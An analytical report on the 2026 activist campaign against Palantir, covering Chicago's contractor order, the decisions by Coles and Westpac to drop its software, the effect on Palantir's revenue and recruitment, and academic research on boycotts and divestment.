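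Palantir does not appear to have responded publicly to the order. Its usual defence, that it follows its customers' instructions within the law, would be relevant because the order concerns violations, not a company's choice of customers.

### How the federal government could challenge Chicago

DHS has already accused Johnson of punishing businesses that help ICE, according to News Radio KOTA's *Chicago mayor demands companies reveal whether leaders ‘reflect diversity’ for city contracts* (2026). The accusation could lead to a lawsuit, since the US Constitution bars states and cities from discriminating against the federal government or against companies because they work for it.

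Two earlier cases show the risk. In 2000, in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business in Burma, because the law conflicted with the sanctions Congress had chosen. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against King County, Washington, which had tried to stop companies at its airport from servicing ICE's deportation flights. The court held that the county could not single out ICE's contractors even though it owned the airport. That court's rulings do not bind judges in Illinois, who could still follow its reasoning.

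Chicago would be most open to a legal challenge if it refused Palantir simply for working with ICE. It would have a better defence if it applied one standard to all contractors and acted only on proven civil rights violations. This may be why the disclosure rule covers work for any government. A rejected firm could also argue that the city had punished it over an accusation without a fair hearing. Requiring only disclosure is easier to defend, although a firm could still claim that the rule's purpose was to draw up a blacklist.

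Opponents could also attack a part of the order unrelated to ICE. According to Talamonti (2026), in *Johnson’s order could make contractors ‘revisit’ practices*, contractors must report the diversity of their workforce, and Johnson wants to know whether they reflect the taxpayers who fund their work.

### Coles: pressure, price or performance

Coles signed a three-year deal in early 2024 to use Palantir's Foundry software and AI platform across more than 800 stores. The software combined 10 billion rows of data from the supermarket's older systems, according to Information Age's *Coles dumps Palantir after pressure campaign* (2026). Coles used it to draw up staff rosters, plan bakery production and analyse sales.

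Cutting one paid hour per store per day would save Coles about 300,000 hours a year. The company credits the software with "operational efficiencies" but does not appear to have published what it saved or paid.

In September 2026 Coles confirmed that it would not renew its contract with Palantir, which ends in 2027. The activist group GetUp claimed victory. It had collected more than 85,000 signatures and placed digital billboards near 700 stores. By its account, Coles first ignored the campaign, then sent letters demanding that GetUp withdraw its advertisements and apologise, and changed course only as a shareholder vote approached.

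Coles did not mention the campaign when it explained the decision. It said the two companies had "agreed to conclude their partnership" and that the technology had "delivered value", particularly in rostering, store operations and supply chain planning. It denied that the software monitored workers or customers, or gave Palantir access to security cameras. Information Age's report includes no separate comment from Palantir.

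Poor performance is the least likely reason, unless Coles was just being polite. Price is harder to rule out, because nobody has published the terms of a renewal. About a month before the Palantir announcement, iTnews' *Coles' tech teams to be impacted as outsourcing to Accenture deepens* reported that Coles was also handing more technology work to the consultancy Accenture. But Accenture is Palantir's partner on the NHS platform, so hiring Accenture does not require dropping Palantir.

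Pressure probably played a part in Coles' decision to let its Palantir contract expire. When Coles signed the deal, it said "we are only just beginning" and described a detailed plan of work for the coming years. It is odd for a company to praise software, plan to do more with it and then drop it after one contract. Coles had not made clear what it would use instead, according to iTnews' *Coles to end data analytics work with Palantir*, which suggests that it had not already chosen a better product. Waiting for the contract to expire gave it time to find a replacement.

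### Westpac: a promised review and an unconfirmed exit

GetUp used similar tactics against Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks. Its petition drew more than 28,000 signatures, and other campaigners emailed executives and protested outside branches. The news site Capital Brief reported that Westpac would let its contract with Palantir expire within 18 months, but Information Age's *Westpac reportedly dumping Palantir after public pressure* (2026) notes that a spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny this. AFSC's record that the bank "confirmed" in November 2026 that it would end the contract is therefore wrong, or at least premature.

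Westpac uses Palantir's software for cybersecurity and regulatory compliance, under a contract reportedly worth seven figures. Westpac said that Palantir had no access to customer data, and that the bank was reassessing some suppliers as part of a "broader technology simplification". If the report is right, Westpac may cite this simplification as its reason for leaving. Palantir declined to discuss confidential commercial arrangements but repeated that its customers control their data.

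Westpac's sustainability report confirms that the bank will commission an outside review of how it applies its responsible sourcing and human rights policies to important technology suppliers in Australia. GetUp and the Sustainable Investment Exchange, a share trading platform, had filed a resolution for the bank's annual meeting on 16 December, with support from 173 shareholders. Australian law lets as few as 100 shareholders propose one. Information Age understands that the two organisations withdrew the resolution after Westpac agreed to the review. This is much better evidence of the campaign's influence than the timing of a contract's expiry.

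How much the review achieves depends on its scope. If it covers only Palantir's work for Westpac, which is cybersecurity and compliance software, the reviewers may find little wrong. The campaigners object to the company's work for ICE and for Israel's military. Westpac warns in its guidance to investors that it could be "directly linked to" human rights harm through its suppliers, which leaves room for the review to consider that work too. The bank could settle the matter by publishing the review's terms and findings, and by saying whether a supplier can lose a contract because of its work for other customers.

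## Effects on Palantir's business

Palantir's sales have grown faster during the campaign than at any other time since it went public, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, which ended on the second day of the week of action, revenue was 96 per cent higher than a year earlier. Gerut reports that the company expects revenue of about $8.53 billion for the whole year, which implies roughly $4.5 billion in 2025. Palantir may still have lost sales because of the pressure, most likely outside the US, where growth is much slower.

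### Where the growth comes from

The table compares the latest quarter with the same quarter in 2025. The foreign sales figures for 2025 come from Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Those for 2026 are 金融界's totals minus US sales.

| Customers | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | $397 million | $984 million | 148% |
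| US government | $486 million | $953 million | 96% |
| Foreign companies | $152 million | $184 million | 21% |
| Foreign governments | $147 million | $192 million | 31% |

For the first time, US companies spent more on Palantir than the US government did. Foreign customers also spent more than before, but their share of Palantir's revenue fell from 25 to 16 per cent.

Palantir had 911 customers in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. Much of the growth since then has come from existing customers spending more. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the average US corporate customer paid 88 per cent more than in the previous 12 months. The 20 largest customers overall paid an average of $146 million each, or about $2.9 billion in total, which was roughly 40 per cent of revenue over the period.

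### What the disputed contracts are worth

The three public contracts with known prices are small by comparison. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, their annual value as a share of Palantir's expected 2026 revenue is:

- NHS platform: £330 million ÷ 7 years = £47 million, or about $61 million (0.7 per cent)
- Metropolitan Police: £25.3 million, or about $33 million (0.4 per cent)
- New York's public hospitals: about $2.5 million (0.03 per cent)

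Palantir took in about $25 million a day in the third quarter, so a year of the NHS contract equals roughly two and a half days' sales. The loss is smaller than that because other companies share the NHS money, the contract runs until 2029, and Palantir may bid again at both the NHS and the Met. Only the New York contract has probably ended.

New business more than covers these sums. On the November earnings call, Palantir described four companies that had moved from trials to full contracts, worth $29 million, $21 million, $15 million and $11.5 million a year. Together they will pay $76.5 million a year, more than the annual value of the NHS contract. Palantir did not name the companies, which make industrial materials, sports goods, home appliances and clothing. It may have withheld the names because three of the companies probably sell to the public and would be natural targets for the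 campaign's letters, but suppliers often keep customers' names confidential for other reasons.

Palantir's 2026 accounts would not yet show much damage in any case. The company spreads the revenue from a contract over its term, so lost renewals "would not be fully reflected" in its results until later, according to its annual report to US regulators for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Coles will be paying Palantir until 2027.

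The value of new contracts is a better early sign than revenue, and it grew much more slowly. The total value of contracts signed in the third quarter rose by only 6 per cent, to $2.9 billion. The value of those with US companies rose by 11 per cent, to $1.5 billion, so the value of contracts with all other customers hardly changed. Protest could be one reason for the slow growth, but these figures cover only one quarter, and a few large deals can change a quarter's total considerably.

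### Slower sales abroad

Constanze and Vorkul wrote in August 2026 that "business for Palantir is not going well now in Europe." They pointed out that the Swiss army had decided against the software and that France's domestic intelligence agency no longer wanted it. Palantir's published figures combine all foreign customers, so they don't show whether business in Europe is going badly.

Palantir's sales to foreign companies have almost stopped growing from one quarter to the next, but the protests cannot explain this weakness, because annual growth was lower before they spread. These sales reached $182 million in the second quarter of 2026, 2 per cent more than in the first, according to StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, and rose by another 1 per cent in the third. Their annual growth was 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the campaign's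 activity abroad, and twice that a year later.

Sales to foreign governments fit the campaigners' account better. Annual growth in these sales fell from 66 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 31 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If it had stayed at 66 per cent, Palantir would have taken in about $52 million more that quarter, or 2 per cent of its total revenue. This is a generous upper limit for the campaign's effect on these sales, because growth in 2025 came mainly from Britain and Palantir would not win new British contracts of that size every year.

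Britain matters more to Palantir's sales to foreign governments than to the company as a whole. The NHS contract, worth about $15 million a quarter, equals 8 per cent of those sales. If campaigners persuade the NHS to choose another supplier in 2029, Palantir will lose that revenue and the customer it can cite when selling to other health services.

Karp instead attributes the gap to Europe and Canada falling behind in adopting AI, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. If that were the only cause, US rivals selling similar software would have the same trouble there. A third explanation is the wish to avoid depending on an American supplier, which was a major concern for British MPs. That would hurt those rivals too, and would persist even if Palantir stopped working with ICE and Israel.

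### Recruiting and dissent

Palantir had 4,429 full-time employees at the end of 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2020. Morningstar's *Palantir Technologies Inc* lists 4,634, an increase of less than 5 per cent in a year when revenue is almost doubling. The company may be struggling to recruit, or it may not need many more people. In its annual report, Palantir says it has "at times" had difficulty hiring and keeping qualified staff, but it does not blame activists. Headcount also does not measure how many engineers never applied, the group the student pledges were meant to reach.

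Open dissent has come mostly from former employees. In 2025, 13 of them published a letter criticising Palantir's work with the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2026). In 2019, when the company was much smaller, 60 current employees signed the petition against the ICE contracts. Staff who disagree may have resigned or decided to keep quiet. *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (Hilden, 2026) quotes a Politico report that other employees left in 2025 to work for the new administration and its cost-cutting initiative, DOGE.

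Palantir pays its employees partly in shares, so resigning on principle could have been very expensive while the share price rose eightfold. But the company tells investors it worries that staff who have become rich will have less reason to stay. It also says that it has had no work stoppages and believes its employee relations are strong.

### What Palantir tells investors about activism

In its annual report, Palantir says that its work for governments and "certain sensitive industries" has brought criticism from activists, protests at its properties and greater security risks. It warns that the damage to its reputation could drive customers away, make new ones harder to win and hurt recruitment, and that responding to protests could divert resources and raise costs. US companies list many risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is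 not evidence that customers have left.

In the same passage, Palantir gives a less common warning that "being perceived as yielding to activism" could damage its relations with other customers, including government agencies. The company thus sees a commercial risk in meeting campaigners' demands as well as in ignoring them.

Palantir's direct costs so far look modest. The case against London's mayor cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million, and Palantir has not published its own legal costs. If it spent the same amount, the case cost it about four hours' revenue. Its lobbyists have promoted hospitals' use of the software to members of Congress, but a company selling to hospitals would probably do that even without protests.

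### What executives have said

Karp took pride in the criticism for much of 2025. That November he told investors, "We power ICE. We've supported Israel," and added that he did not know why this was controversial, according to Business Chief's *Why Has Palantir CEO Alex Karp Lauded its Anti-Woke Culture?*. On the same call he described Palantir as the first company to be "completely anti-woke", Fortune (2025) reported. *Palantir CEO slams ‘parasitic’ critics calling the tech a surveillance tool* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes his promise that patriotism "will make you rich".

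By February 2026, ICE's operations in Minnesota had set off widespread protests. When Karp presented Palantir's results that month, he defended the company's safeguards against government overreach but did not mention Minnesota, according to LexisNexis' *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales*. The manifesto Palantir posted in April was blunter about people who object to AI weapons, warning that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" on the subject. In August, after another record quarter, Karp joked, "I'm struggling with our current popularity" (Benzinga's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Takes a Shot at Silicon Valley Culture* (2026)).

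His tone changed in November, a week after the Democrats won the midterm elections. "All of our products are essentially progressive," he told Politico in an interview quoted by Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026), and he described himself as a lifelong Democrat. He also said Trump's immigration crackdown "kinda went too far". Palantir had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, to advise it before possible congressional investigations.

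Tangermann (2026), in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*, interprets the change as an attempt to avoid scrutiny by the new Congress, and the timing strongly supports this. The protests may have contributed indirectly by making Democratic politicians want to distance themselves from Palantir, but the election was the immediate cause. Karp announced no change to the company's work for ICE.

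### Whether protest helps Palantir

Some of the pressure may have made Palantir more attractive to its most important customers. An army that builds its planning around one company's software needs to know that the company will not withdraw during a war. In 2018 Google declined to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven after its employees protested, and Palantir took on the work. Each protest that Palantir withstands gives defence officials more evidence that it will not withdraw as Google did.

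The sales figures are consistent with this. US government revenue grew by 66 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, by 90 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and by 96 per cent in the third. But the administration was spending heavily on deportations and fighting a war with Iran, so it would probably have bought much more software even without protests. The best evidence for the argument is Maven, where protests by a rival's own staff changed who supplied the Pentagon's system but did not stop the Pentagon from getting it.

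Any advantage also depends on who is in government. A reputation for standing by ICE helps Palantir with the officials who run the agency now, but could hurt it if a Democratic president appoints their successors in 2029. Hiring Tester is consistent with preparing for that possibility. The campaign could therefore affect Palantir's earnings under the next administration even if it fails to persuade the current one.

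### What research on boycotts and divestment has found

The boycott of apartheid South Africa is the usual model for divestment campaigns. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) tested the boycott's effect on share prices using event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given the rest of the market. Political pressure, shareholder pressure and companies' own withdrawals from South Africa had little discernible effect on the value of the banks and companies involved. The boycott may still have isolated the South African government politically, which share prices would not necessarily reflect.

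That result probably carries over to the sale of Palantir shares, since plenty of other investors want them. Protests can have a larger effect. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, applied a similar method to protests against US corporations between 1962 and 1990. Share prices reacted more to protests that concerned workers or consumers and to those that received more media coverage. They reacted less when the media had already covered the company heavily, perhaps because investors had other information. The reaction to protests against Palantir may therefore be smaller, since few companies get more coverage and most of the people its critics want to protect are neither its workers nor its consumers.

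Such an effect would be hard to detect in Palantir's share price. The company was worth about $430 billion in early November 2026, around 50 times its expected revenue for the year, so its value depends mostly on hopes of growth. On the evening it announced its record quarter, the shares rose about 1.5 per cent, then fell 3.6 per cent during a wider sell-off in technology shares. A year earlier they had fallen nearly 19 per cent in a month, which Mohanty and Panda (2025) attributed to caution about expensive AI companies. A protest that cost shareholders 1 per cent, or $4.3 billion, would be hard to distinguish from these other movements.

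Campaigners care more about a company's conduct than its share price. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied how companies responded to boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to make concessions when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. The study relied on boycotts that newspapers had reported, so it provides little evidence about the many that went unreported.

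King's findings suggest that Palantir, whose sales have nearly doubled in a year, is unlikely to make concessions. Customers such as Coles and Westpac are more likely to, because they deal with the public every day, have competitors nearby and could drop Palantir without giving up their main business. Research on consumer boycotts therefore applies far more to them than to Palantir, which supports the campaign's decision to pressure companies that buy the software.

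None of the three studies measures how protest affects government purchases, which still supply about half of Palantir's revenue. Agencies do not lose sales when the public is angry with them, and they respond to ministers, legislators and courts. In Britain, procurement law also limits how far they can act on disapproval of a supplier. Evidence from supermarkets and banks is therefore of little use in predicting how the NHS will respond to protest, and of even less use for ICE or the Pentagon.
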